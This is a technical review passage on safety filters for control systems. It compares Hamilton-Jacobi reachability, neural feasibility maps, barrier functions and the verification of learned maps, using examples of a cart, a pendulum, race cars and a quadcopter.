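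Schäfer and colleagues describe their feasible set as "globally verified", which is a strong claim for a nonlinear device. A successful MPC query proves only that one pair is safe according to the model. Because there are infinitely many pairs, verifying the whole set also requires an argument that extends each result to nearby pairs, such as safe rounding or a margin.

They also say the set represents all safe combinations of states and actions, but a finite horizon and a local solver can each cause safe pairs to be rejected. More seriously, the verification applies to the model, so some certified pairs could be unsafe if the hardware has more friction or a weaker motor than the model. Training on the hardware also tests the model, but only in the states the device visits.

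### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Unlike a yes/no map, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability shows how close each state is to danger. It computes a value V for each state, which is the smallest signed distance from the limits that the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. If V is negative, a violation is inevitable. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, unrestricted by a horizon or a terminal set.

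For the cart moving towards the wall, the value is the distance left after full braking:

V = d − v²/4

At 1.15 m and 2 m/s, V is 0.15 m. The action −0.5 reduces it to about 2 mm.

For most systems nobody knows such a formula, so a program computes V on a grid. A version for time steps starts by setting V to the present distance from the limits. It then sweeps over the grid repeatedly and replaces each value by

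the smaller of the present distance and the best V that one action can reach

For the state at 1.15 m and 2 m/s, the first value is 1.15. After one sweep it is 0.96, because even full braking brings the cart that close to the wall. After five sweeps it is 0.40, and after ten it is 0.15 and no longer changes. In continuous time, the same reasoning leads to the partial differential equation that the method is named after.

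These values approach the right answer from above, so stopping the sweeps too early produces false acceptances. The controllable sets, by contrast, grow from inside the safe region, so stopping early causes only false rejections. The grid adds another error because the next state usually lies between grid points, and the program has to interpolate V at every sweep. As a precaution, designers often certify only states with V ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive margin.

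The slope of V also gives the best emergency action, the one that lowers V least or raises it most. For the cart, V changes at the rate −v − a·v/2. This rate is zero under full braking and −2 m/s when coasting at 2 m/s, so one step of coasting uses up 0.2 m of the margin. A standard filter passes every proposal unchanged until V falls to ε, then switches to the best emergency action.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, recommend this grid method for systems with few state variables and known equations, because it gives the closest approximation to the largest safe set. Their running example is a small car on a race track, whose state consists of two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a turning rate. The car must keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so it is not allowed to stop. A predictive filter for this car could not use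 standstill as its terminal set and would need another, such as a slow lap that the car can repeat forever. The Hamilton-Jacobi computation finds the safe states directly, without a terminal set.

Five state variables are close to the limit, however. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues put it at fewer than six for most purposes. With 50 points per axis and four bytes per value, the memory grows as follows:

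| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 10 kB |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 25 MB |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 1.25 GB |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 62.5 GB |
| 7 | 781 billion | 3.1 TB |

The program also has to visit every point in every sweep. Wang and colleagues mention handling larger systems without learning by splitting the system into smaller parts or using a simplified model with fewer variables. Both take additional design work. For systems with many state variables, they prefer methods that train a neural network to represent the value or the safe set.

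### Four kinds of filter on one pendulum

The inverted pendulum in Wabersich and colleagues' tutorial is a small enough problem that a stored map can be compared with online planning. The pendulum weighs 2 kg, is one metre long, and must stay within 0.3 rad of upright and below 0.6 rad/s. The motor can apply at most 3 N·m, which is enough to hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 rad. If the pendulum is at rest between that angle and 0.3 rad, it is within its limits but will inevitably fall.

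They computed V on a grid of 101 × 201 points and looked 2.5 seconds ahead, which took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. To allow for numerical errors, they certified only states with V ≥ 0.02.

They compare this filter with the switching filter described earlier, a control barrier function, and predictive filters with different horizons. Their barrier function is a quadratic function of angle and speed that is positive inside an ellipse. At every moment, the barrier filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one among those that keep the function's value from falling too quickly.

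The switching filter's safe set is also an ellipse, and by the published formulas the two ellipses cover about 17 and 19 per cent of the permitted angles and speeds. With the pendulum's equations linearised around the upright position, the largest possible safe set covers roughly half. The main results were:

| Filter | Safe set | Behaviour of the torque |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | about 17% of the permitted range | chatters at the edge |
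| Barrier function | about 19% | smooth |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | contains both ellipses | chatters less than the switching filter |
| Predictive, N = 20 | slightly larger again | smooth |

The predictive filter's set is larger than the Hamilton-Jacobi set only because of the 0.02 margin. Without numerical errors, the designer could set this margin to zero, and no other method could then certify more states than the Hamilton-Jacobi method. Wabersich and colleagues also point out that the chattering comes from the switching rule, not the stored values, so a smoother rule could use the same map.

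The predictive filter had a slightly larger safe set and smoother torque, but it needed several orders of magnitude more online computation than the other filters. With N = 2, its safe set fit inside the Hamilton-Jacobi set. For this pendulum, a minute of offline computation therefore achieves almost as much as planning 20 steps ahead at every sampling instant. The grid has only 20,301 points because the pendulum has two state variables. At 100 points per axis, the chain of five pendulums would need 10²⁰ points.

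## Feasibility maps learned by neural networks

A grid stores every value separately, although neighbouring values are usually almost the same. A neural network represents the whole map with one formula, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. For a system with five state variables, a grid with 50 points per axis takes 1.25 GB. In *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, Didier and Zeilinger (2024) describe the safety of a simulated race car with five state variables using a network whose roughly 4,400 weights fit into 18 kB.

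### From solver answers to a network

A designer replaces the table in four steps:

1. Choose many states, or state-action pairs, from the region in which the system will operate.
2. Solve the planning problem for each of them offline and store the answer as a label.
3. Adjust the weights until the network's outputs match the labels closely.
4. At run time, evaluate the network for the present query.

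Evaluating the network takes the same time for any horizon. The race car's planning problem covers 50 steps, and one evaluation takes about 4,300 multiplications. With a horizon of 500 steps, an evaluation would take no more, and only the labelling would be slower.

Labelling can still take a lot of computation. Didier and Zeilinger collected about 12 million training states, which took 20 hours on 48 processor cores, and another 6 million for validation. A five-dimensional grid with 26 points per axis has about as many states as the training set, so the network saved memory but not much offline computation. The labels can also be wrong. If the solver fails to find a plan that exists, the network learns a false rejection.

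### Labels, values and corrected actions

The network can learn three different things. For the cart at 1.15 m and 2 m/s, with a proposal to coast, they are:

| Target | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Yes/no label | no |
| Safety value after the action | −0.05 m |
| Corrected action (N = 11) | −0.5 m/s² |

*Bilevel optimisation with embedded neural networks* (2023), which combines production scheduling with control, uses the yes/no label. It solves a control problem at every point of a mesh, labels each point 1 if feasible and −1 if infeasible, and fits a network whose output's sign predicts feasibility. The label doesn't show how far a point is from being feasible, so coasting at 2 m/s would get the same −1 at 1.15 m as at half a metre.

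A safety value distinguishes these two cases. Its sign gives the label, and its size can be compared with an error bound. *A Decomposition Approach to Solving Numerical Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) describes two options: testing the sign of a value whose maximum error is known, or training a classifier directly on the labels.

Like a stored map, a learned map can assign a value to each state or to each state-action pair. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs. Didier and Zeilinger name the larger sampling space as a drawback of pairs. For the race car, it would have seven dimensions instead of five.

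The corrected action is the hardest target to learn from solver answers. Didier and Zeilinger give the example of a car heading straight for an obstacle. Steering fully left and fully right can both be optimal corrections. If the training data contain both, a network that minimises its average error may output an action in between, steering the car straight ahead.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn corrections without imitating a solver. They first train a network Q(x, u) from trial and error to estimate the worst violation that will follow an action, with negative values meaning safe. A second network then learns to output an action p that minimises

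(p − u)² + λ · max(0, Q(x, p) + δ)

where u is the proposal, δ a safety margin and λ a large weight. The formula scores each action separately, so it gives no reason to average left and right. In their tests, the second network was 18 times as fast as comparing 1,025 random actions.

### One evaluation per certificate

The exact predictive control barrier function h is the smallest total excess over the limits that any plan can achieve, and computing it takes a planning problem at every step. Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, replaced this computation with a network. Didier and Zeilinger's later version also certifies safe proposals without any optimisation. With ĥ for the network's estimate of h, each step runs as follows:

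1. Use the model to predict the state after the proposed action.
2. Evaluate ĥ there. If the result is zero or negative, apply the proposal.
3. Otherwise, find the largest reduction in ĥ that any permitted action can achieve in one step.
4. Apply the action closest to the proposal that achieves at least a share c of that reduction.

Steps 3 and 4 search for a single action, which for the race car means 2 numbers instead of the 100 in a full plan. The action found in step 3 is always a valid solution to step 4, so the filter always has an action to return, though not necessarily a safe one. If every action would increase ĥ, the filter sets c to 1 and takes the action that increases ĥ least.

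Inside the safe set, the exact h is zero, so even a tiny positive error in ĥ makes the filter reject a safe action. Didier and Zeilinger therefore train the network on negative values there, which measure how far all the limits could be tightened at once with a single plan still satisfying them. For the cart at 1.15 m and 2 m/s, this value is about −0.15 m, ignoring the terminal condition.

They tested the change on a pendulum with networks that were deliberately too small, at 10,000 random states. Inside the safe set, the network trained on zeros altered the proposals 9.3 times as much as the exact filter did, and the network trained on negative values altered them 3.5 times as much. Lowering c from 1 to 0.2 reduced these factors to 1.9 and 1.35.

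### What an error bound leaves open

Suppose that ĥ differs from h by at most ε at every state in the region of operation. Let Δ be the reduction in h that the exact function guarantees from the present state. Didier and Zeilinger prove that, without disturbances,

h(next) − h(now) ≤ −c·Δ + 4ε

Two of the four ε's arise because the filter evaluates the network at both states to measure progress. The other two account for the network's error in estimating how much reduction is possible. Far from the safe set, Δ is large and h falls. Once c·Δ is below 4ε, the bound no longer guarantees that h falls, so the system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set whose size depends on ε. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability. With c = 0.2, the filter intervenes less, but h is guaranteed to fall only while Δ exceeds 20ε.

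This is weaker than a certificate that the limits will hold, so the designer again has to set the cart's limit short of the wall. The theorem also requires errors and disturbances small enough to keep the system inside the region where the bound holds. For a continuous network, some finite ε always exists, but the proof does not show how large it is.

Errors matter most near the edge of the safe set, where Δ is too small to absorb them. For the race car, Didier and Zeilinger therefore trained the network on the cube root of the value. This turns 0.001 into 0.1 and 1,000 into 10, so errors near zero count for more in training.

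### The race car in simulation

The simulated car started at 3 m/s among nine round obstacles, driven by a controller that ignored them. From five starting positions, over 70 steps each, the filter steered it around all of them. The average computing times were:

| Task | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Certify a safe proposal with the network | 0.26 |
| Correct an unsafe proposal with the network | 37 |
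| Solve both planning problems of the exact method | 500 |

Certifying was about 1,900 times as fast as the exact method, and correcting was 13 times as fast. The car needs a new action every 20 ms. Certifying takes less time than that, but correcting takes almost twice as long, and the corrections prevent the collisions. The simulation could pause for corrections, but a real car would need a faster solver or a stored backup action. The learned function is also specific to this arrangement of obstacles, so if one moves, the designer has to label new states and train again.

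### Sampling at the edge of safety

Neural reachability does not need labels from a solver. DeepReach, a 2021 method by Bansal and Tomlin, trains a network to represent the Hamilton-Jacobi value V. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error in satisfying the differential equation for V at sampled states. It starts at the end of the horizon, where V is the present distance from the limits, and works backwards in time.

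DeepReach samples states uniformly, so few of them lie near the edge of the safe set. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, find that edge directly. Pontryagin's principle is a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory meets. A trajectory that barely stays safe touches the limit without crossing it, and for the cart that means reaching d = 0 with v = 0. The principle also gives the action leading up to this point, which is full braking. Running the motion backwards from the wall gives:

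| Time before touching (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1.00 |

These states lie exactly on the braking curve d = v²/4, and finding them required no search over plans. For a general system, the program finds many such touching points, integrates backwards from each, and scatters training samples around the resulting paths.

Dallas and colleagues tried this on a model of a car with eight state variables, driven at the limits of its grip around an oval track. It had to stay within 3 m of the centre line. They drew 60 per cent of the training states near a boundary, chosen either uniformly or with Pontryagin's principle, and trained four networks for each setting. The average failure rates were:

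| Setting | Uniform | Pontryagin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 30,000 training epochs | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 3 layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 layers, 70,000 epochs, 4.5 s horizon | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 3 layers, 70,000 epochs, 6 s horizon | 0.47 | 0.36 |

With longer training the gap narrowed, and the failure rate fell to 0.08. The method thus makes training more efficient, but the filter is still far from guaranteeing safety. The learned safe sets also had a better reported overlap with a reference set, at 0.70 against 0.40 for the smallest network. The reference was a larger DeepReach network, because nobody can compute the exact set for this car, so the two may share errors.

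Dallas and colleagues then put the filter in a real drive-by-wire car, where it took about 3 ms per decision. While a driver tried to race around the oval, the filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 rad and cut the torque by more than 1,200 N·m before the turns. The car slowed from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s and stayed on the track. In a later simulation of one turn, the driver's own steering took the car off the track. They give no failure rate for the real car.

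### Viability from recorded data

Some machines have neither a reliable model nor a simulator, only records of past operation. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such records without solving any planning problem. Each record contains a state, an action, the next state and whether a limit was broken. Their method, MoViL, starts with the set of all states within the limits and repeats three steps:

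1. Label a record 1 if it broke no limit and its next state is in the current set. Otherwise, label it 0.
2. Train a network to estimate, from the state alone, the probability of a 1.
3. Remove states for which this probability is below 10 per cent.

After k rounds, the set approximates the states from which the system can stay safe for k steps. As with the Hamilton-Jacobi sweeps, stopping too early leaves false acceptances. A wrongly removed state is never restored and can cause further removals. In round k, the method therefore keeps every state that was followed by k safe steps in the recorded data, even if the network would reject it.

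At the end, two more networks estimate the same probability for a state-action pair. An action passes if both estimates are at least 0.99.

The 10 per cent rule makes the result depend on how the system was driven while the data were recorded. If the cart's recorded accelerations were uniformly random, only one in ten was braking at 1.6 m/s² or harder. Apart from the protected records, the rule then keeps only states from which braking at 1.6 m/s² is enough. At 2 m/s it requires 1.25 m of room, although the cart can stop in 1 m, so it falsely rejects some safe states. But if the records contain no full acceleration near the wall, the score for that action is an extrapolation and can be wrong in either direction.

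Wang and Zhang checked the learned set on a simulated car that moves at constant speed past a round obstacle. They trained on 200,000 records and compared the results at 60,000 states with a Hamilton-Jacobi solution on a grid. FVI and FISOR are earlier learning methods, and FVI also uses a known model:

| Method | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
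| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 |

Wang and Zhang emphasise overlap with the reference set, and MoViL's set overlaps best. For a safety oracle, FISOR's set looks preferable because almost all its errors were false rejections. The table covers only the map of states, and Wang and Zhang report no such error rates for the action score, which is used for certification.

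MoViL met the safety cost limit of 10 per episode on all 17 benchmark tasks in robotics and driving, with the lowest average cost of seven methods. Its average was 0.3 to 0.4, so some violations remained, possibly because when an action fails the test, the filter picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates, even if that action also fails.

### Why a small average error proves little

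Suppose a learned map of the cart accepts every state up to 2 cm beyond the true edge and makes no other mistake. It classifies about 99 per cent of states correctly over distances up to 2 m and speeds up to 2 m/s, but a cart that goes the full 2 cm beyond the edge hits the wall at 0.28 m/s.

Random test states rarely fall into this strip, but a learning controller may end up there constantly. If its reward rises with speed, the accepted action with the highest reward is often the one closest to the edge. When the map accepts an unsafe action that earns more reward, training makes that action more likely, unless the reward also penalises the crash.

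In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an object has to stay within 1 m of the origin, but the reward is highest 2 m away and contains no safety term. When they trained the filter with the full weight λ, all test runs that started from a state where safety was possible stayed safe. With a quarter of that weight, only 0.01 per cent stayed safe, and the average return rose from −220.6 to −208.2 because the controller had learned to exploit the actions that the weaker filter allowed.

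The full method also trains the network on runs in which a backup policy takes over, so that the data include the results of its actions. Without this data, the share of safe runs fell to an average of 84 per cent and varied widely between three repetitions. On a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, the full method kept all but two of 4,096 walks (99.95 per cent) out of a protected area. Zhang and colleagues say that the learned controller has no formal guarantee.

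### An error bound with a margin

The margin that designers use with grids, V ≥ ε, also works for a learned V. If the network's error is at most ε at every state, the margin rules out false acceptances, to the extent that the MPC model is accurate. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues suggest building the network with a limit on its slope, then testing it on a grid after training to obtain ε.

For the cart, on a grid with spacings of 2 cm and 0.02 m/s, the true V can change by up to 2 cm between grid points. If the network has the same slope limits, its output can also change by up to 2 cm. If the network's largest error at any grid point is 1 cm, ε is the sum of these three amounts, 5 cm. At 1.15 m and 2 m/s, this margin lowers the largest accepted action from −0.48 to about −0.98. If the network also underestimates V by the full 5 cm, the largest accepted action falls to about −1.48.

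The test takes 10,201 grid points for the cart but about 10 billion for a system with five state variables. Checking the network this way requires the grid that the network was supposed to replace.

A margin without a proven error bound reduces the risk of accepting an unsafe point but does not eliminate it. *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2020) trains a classifier to recognise safe operating points of a power grid, and accepts a point only if its "safe" score exceeds its "unsafe" score by a chosen margin. The margin reduces the number of unsafe points accepted near the boundary, but can make the grid more expensive to run.

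### Statistical bounds

The designer can also draw random states that the map accepts, run the filtered system from each and count the violations. If n independent runs produce none, the violation rate is below

ln(1/β) / n

with confidence 1 − β. At 99 per cent confidence, 460 clean runs bound the rate at 1 per cent and 4,600 at 0.1 per cent. If 5 of the 4,600 runs fail, the bound is about 0.28 per cent. The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, which makes this the most practical check for large systems.

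*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies bounds of this kind to neural reachability, for avoiding collisions between several vehicles and for landing a rocket. Tolerating some failed samples lets the designer certify a larger set, but with a weaker guarantee. Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction are equivalent for this purpose. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) also derives identical sets from both, but notes that their guarantees have different interpretations. Scenario optimisation bounds the error of the particular set learned from the available data.

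Didier and Zeilinger report, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that their pendulum has a probability above 99.75 per cent of staying in the region where they trained the network. They give no such figure for the race car.

None of these bounds guarantees anything about a particular unsampled state. The remaining 0.1 per cent of violations may all come from one small region, and they may be severe. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes a similar point about conformal prediction, where a set can contain the next sample with the required probability and still be far from the full set of reachable states.

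The bounds also assume that future states come from the same distribution as the test states. The designer therefore has to repeat the test whenever training changes the learning controller, as with the sampled check of a predictive filter's margins.

### Formal verification

A formal proof covers every state in a region, including unsampled ones. It must show that the accepted set lies within the limits and is control invariant according to the model. Once this is proved, how closely the network matches the planning problem no longer matters.

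Large networks are hard to verify. Many networks use neurons that are either off or linear, so the whole network is linear once we know which neurons are off. The race car's network has 160 neurons in its hidden layers, which allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Verification software can rule out most of them in groups, but *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that the commonly used logic-based solvers scale poorly to deep networks. Most methods also require full knowledge of the system's dynamics.

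*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reduces the work by replacing each neuron with linear upper and lower bounds and passing these bounds through the network. If the result is too loose to prove the claim, the software splits the region and tries again. Using a small network also reduces the work. The algorithm in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) takes a network with a single hidden layer and searches for a set on which the network is provably valid. This took 8.76 seconds in an example with three state variables.

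The designer can also choose a learned map that is easy to verify. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Piecewise Affine Systems with Feasibility Guarantees* (2024) uses classifiers, such as decision trees, that divide the states into regions with flat faces and can label a region infeasible. For linear dynamics like the cart's, the designer can verify a bounded region by finding a plan at every corner, because averaging these plans gives a plan for every state in between. The amount of checking again grows with the number of regions, which depends on the training data, and with the number of corners, which can double with each added state variable.

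## Dividing the work between offline and online computation

A designer can compute answers in advance to reduce total computation or to meet a deadline that an online solver would miss. A design that helps with one of these goals may not help with the other.

### When a table repays its cost

Suppose a table has E entries, each entry takes as long to compute as one online query (t), and a lookup takes a time l. Filling the table costs E·t, and each lookup then saves t − l. The table has repaid its cost after

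E·t / (t − l)

queries. If a lookup is nearly free, this is simply E, however fast or slow the solver is. The cart's full table has 418,241 entries, so at ten queries a second it repays itself after 11.6 hours of operation. In a training run of a million steps with one query per step, it does so before the halfway point.

A smaller table needs less time in operation to save as much computation as was spent filling it. The table with only the largest certified action for each state takes at most 61,206 queries to fill, as many as the controller would make in 1.7 hours of operation. A faster offline computer also shortens this time. If the desktop that fills the table is 40 times faster than the onboard processor, as in the spacecraft comparison, the full table saves as much computing time as it took to fill after about 17 minutes. No such speed difference is large enough for the quadrotor's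 table of 10¹³ entries, which would need more than 6,000 years at 50 queries a second if both computers were equally fast.

If only total work matters, the controller can, instead of filling the table in advance, solve each query when it first comes up, store the answer and look it up from then on. This never takes more solves than a purely online oracle. But the cart still has to wait for the solver whenever it reaches a new grid point, which may happen when it is close to the wall and moving at 2 m/s.

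### When the solver is too slow

If the solver's worst-case time exceeds the deadline, it doesn't matter how many queries it takes for the time saved online to exceed the time spent offline. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, trained a network to imitate MPC for a simulated quadcopter that needs a new action every 0.1 s. They solved 9.6 million planning problems for the training data, which took 4,100 core-hours, and then trained the network for 37 hours. At run time, evaluating the network and checking its answer took 0.211 ms, compared with 1,592 ms for the solver.

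If we ignore training and the difference between processors, it takes about 9.3 million queries, or eleven days of continuous flight, for the network to save as much computation as the 4,100 core-hours used offline. A single quadcopter may never fly that long, but the designer still needs the network or another faster method, because a solver that takes 1.6 s can't supply an action every 0.1 s.

The comparison depends heavily on how the solver is set up. Hose and colleagues attribute their solver's many iterations partly to the terminal constraint and the lack of a warm start. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) used the same quadcopter benchmark and solver package and measured an average of 21.6 ms per query, with a standard deviation of 34.8 ms. With that setup, the argument for using a network depends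 on the slow queries.

### How a stored map goes out of date

A stored map describes the system as it was when the designer computed it. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, name four things that can change afterwards: the dynamics, the available control authority, outside disturbances and the surroundings. For the cart at 2 m/s, some typical changes have these effects:

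| Change | Room needed (m) | Is the old map still usable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | yes |
| Worn brakes (1.8 m/s²) | 1.11 | no |
| A load that adds a quarter to the mass | 1.25 | no |
| Wall moved 10 cm closer | 1.00 from the new position | yes, if a sensor measures d |
| New limit 20 cm in front of the wall | 1.20 | yes, by looking up d − 0.2 |

If a sensor measures the distance to the wall, d is correct wherever the wall stands. If the cart instead estimates its position from wheel rotation, every lookup after the wall moves uses a distance that is 10 cm too large. A designer can therefore avoid some recomputation by describing the state relative to things that are likely to move.

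When the brakes wear, an online oracle is just as wrong as the map until someone corrects its model. That correction changes only one number, which the next query uses, whereas the map needs new values for all its entries. Both also need a way to detect the change, such as Gruber and Althoff's comparison of each measurement with the model.

### Recomputing, adding an axis or adding an input

The simplest remedy is to compute the map again. This takes about a minute for the cart's table of largest certified actions. At 2 m/s the cart would travel 120 m in that time, so it has to stand still or use a more cautious map until the new one is ready. Recomputing therefore suits changes made while the machine is idle, such as loading it or replacing its brake pads. If the load changes every hour, the table is never used for the 1.7 hours it needs to save as much computation as it took to build, so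 only a deadline for answers could justify it.

The designer can also prepare for the change by adding braking strength as a state variable that stays constant during a plan. Using eleven values from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s² increases the number of entries from 10,201 to 112,211, which take about 11 minutes to compute. The controller then rounds the current braking strength down to one of these values and uses the entries for that value. Adding two more changing quantities, with eleven values each, would raise the total to 13.6 million entries and almost a day of computation.

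Borquez and colleagues propose computing a family of safe sets in this way and querying the one that fits the current conditions. A neural network can represent the family without a grid by taking the changing quantities as extra inputs. These inputs barely increase the network's size, but the training data must cover all the conditions.

### One map for many tracks and surfaces

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one network to estimate the safety value V of a car with eight state variables. Besides the state, the network takes as inputs the road's friction coefficient, the strength of the disturbances to allow for, and the shape of the track. The shape alone takes 1,016 numbers, which give the left and right boundaries at every metre over the next 254 m, as seen from the car, and no grid could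 have that many axes.

At run time, the filter evaluates 129 candidate actions, including the proposed one, in one batch. It applies the candidate closest to the proposal among those that keep V from falling too quickly. If none do, a recovery policy trained together with the map takes over.

In simulation, a deliberately badly tuned controller drove on 11 tracks that were not in the training data. Sahin and colleagues ran it 30 times at each friction coefficient, with the following shares of runs leaving the track:

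| Map | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained only for 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 53% | 53% |
| Trained with friction as an input | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained again for each value | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The single map with friction as an input did as well as six separately trained maps, and the car was at most 0.45 m/s slower with it. Each result of zero violations comes from only 30 runs, so the true violation rate could be as high as 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

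These results assume that the filter knows the friction coefficient. Sahin and colleagues also queried the map with wrong values:

| True friction | Queried friction | Runs leaving the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Errors of up to about 0.1 did no harm, but errors of 0.3 led to violations in roughly 90 per cent of runs at a true value of 0.92. Underestimating the brakes only makes the cart stop too early. For the car, rounding grip in either direction is dangerous, because even an underestimate can make the filter issue cautious commands that push the car off the track.

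One possible precaution is to use the lowest V for any friction value within 10 per cent of the estimate. This version also had no violations and reduced speed by up to 0.7 m/s, but Sahin and colleagues tested it only with that range centred on the true friction.

Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size electric car and told a professional driver to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed 84 per cent of the driver's commands, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. The learned map, which they call an uncertified certificate, doesn't cover the corners of the car. A map trained only on racing circuits also worked at the test site, which supports the claim about track shapes. The evidence about friction is weaker, because the road was always dry and the friction values queried, from 0.80 to 1.00, lay within the range that had caused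 no failures in simulation.

### Splitting the query

A map, learned or not, replaces the solver completely. The designer can instead compute part of each answer offline and leave the rest for run time. The harm that a bad network can do then depends on which part it supplies:

| Prepared offline | Done at run time | Effect of a bad network |
|---|---|---|
| A network that outputs whole plans | simulate and check each plan | more use of the old plan, no violations |
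| A network that imitates the task controller | solve a small filter problem | more corrections, no violations if the filter is sound |
| A learned terminal set | solve a short planning problem | false acceptances if the set is too large |
| A safe set that decides when to call the solver | solve the full problem near the edge | missed queries if the set is too large |

### Checking a network's plan by simulation

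Hose and colleagues use the fact that checking a plan takes far less computation than finding one. At every step, their controller does the following:

1. The network outputs a plan of N actions for the measured state.
2. A program simulates the plan and checks all limits and the terminal set.
3. If the plan passes and scores no worse than the old plan, shifted by one step, the controller adopts it.
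4. Otherwise, the controller continues with the old plan.

The safety proof is the argument for recursive feasibility, with the network in place of the solver. It holds for any network, even an untrained one, because the check rejects every unsafe plan. It still requires an exact model, exact measurements, a valid terminal set and a safe plan at the start. The score comparison in step 3 is there to make sure the system eventually reaches its target, not to keep it safe.

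In the quadcopter simulation, which includes a wall, the network's plan passed the check in 72 per cent of random test states. When Hose and colleagues applied the network's actions unchecked, only 84.8 per cent of runs stayed within the limits. With the check, every run did, and the old plan supplied the action in about 8 per cent of steps. In a simulated chemical reactor, the old plan supplied the action in almost half of the steps, nearly always because it scored better.

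This network chooses the actions itself. To serve as a safety oracle for another controller, it would instead have to complete a plan that begins with that controller's proposed action. Suppose the cart is at 1.15 m and 2 m/s, and the learning controller proposes −0.6, which is safe. If the network completes the plan with ten steps of −1.94, then after the first action the cart needs 0.97 m to stop but has only 0.953 m. The oracle rejects the proposal, although ten slightly better actions would have stopped the cart in time. A bad network can therefore make the oracle reject safe actions, but it can't make the oracle accept unsafe ones.

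### Training without solved examples

Clement and colleagues wanted to avoid solving millions of planning problems for training. Their network, Seq-AMPC, produces the plan one action at a time, using the model to predict the state before choosing the next action. Training adjusts the weights to directly reduce the predicted cost and violations, so it needs no correct plans to copy. Training each network took 0.2 to 1.7 hours on a GPU. They did run the solver on 130,000 sampled states to discard those without a feasible plan, which takes about 47 minutes for the quadcopter at 21.6 ms per state.

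Clement and colleagues also relaxed the comparison of plan costs. Near the target, a new plan and the old one cost almost the same, so the strict rule rejects good plans over tiny differences. Let J be the cost of a plan and ℓ the part of that cost incurred in the step just taken. Shifting the old plan lowers J by at least ℓ. The relaxed rule lets a new plan exceed the shifted plan's cost by up to 0.9·ℓ or 0.01, whichever is smaller. J then still falls by at least 0.1·ℓ in every step, which is enough to prove that the system reaches its target.

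On two of the four simulated tasks, they measured how much this matters. The strict rule accepted 35.7 per cent of the network's plans for a vehicle among obstacles and 4.4 per cent for a robot arm. The relaxed rule accepted 98.3 and 97.1 per cent. In the main tests, with 3,000 runs for each trained network, the results were:

| Task | Plans accepted | Network with check (ms) | Solver, mean and standard deviation (ms) |
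|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.1% | 0.36 | 21.6 ± 34.8 |
| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 0.32 | 29.0 ± 70.4 |
| Vehicle | 98.3% | 0.46 | 12.2 ± 29.0 |
| Robot arm | 97.2% | 0.38 | 35.3 ± 270.2 |

The networks broke a limit in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of runs without the filter and in none with it. The time per decision varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.014 ms, which makes a deadline much easier to plan for.

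Clement and colleagues also varied the horizon for the robot arm. When it grew from 5 to 60 steps, the solver's median time rose from 5.7 to 39 ms, while the time for the network and its check rose from 0.25 to 0.69 ms. The check takes longer for a longer plan because it simulates every step.

The high acceptance rates are weaker evidence of the network's usefulness than they seem. Each run began with a plan from the solver, and replaying that plan also succeeded every time, at a cost no more than 1.6 per cent above that of MPC. With an exact model and a good first plan, the network had little to improve. When the first plan was poor, replaying it gave a cost 11 to 71 per cent above that of MPC, and the network reduced this excess to between 0.1 and 5.3 per cent.

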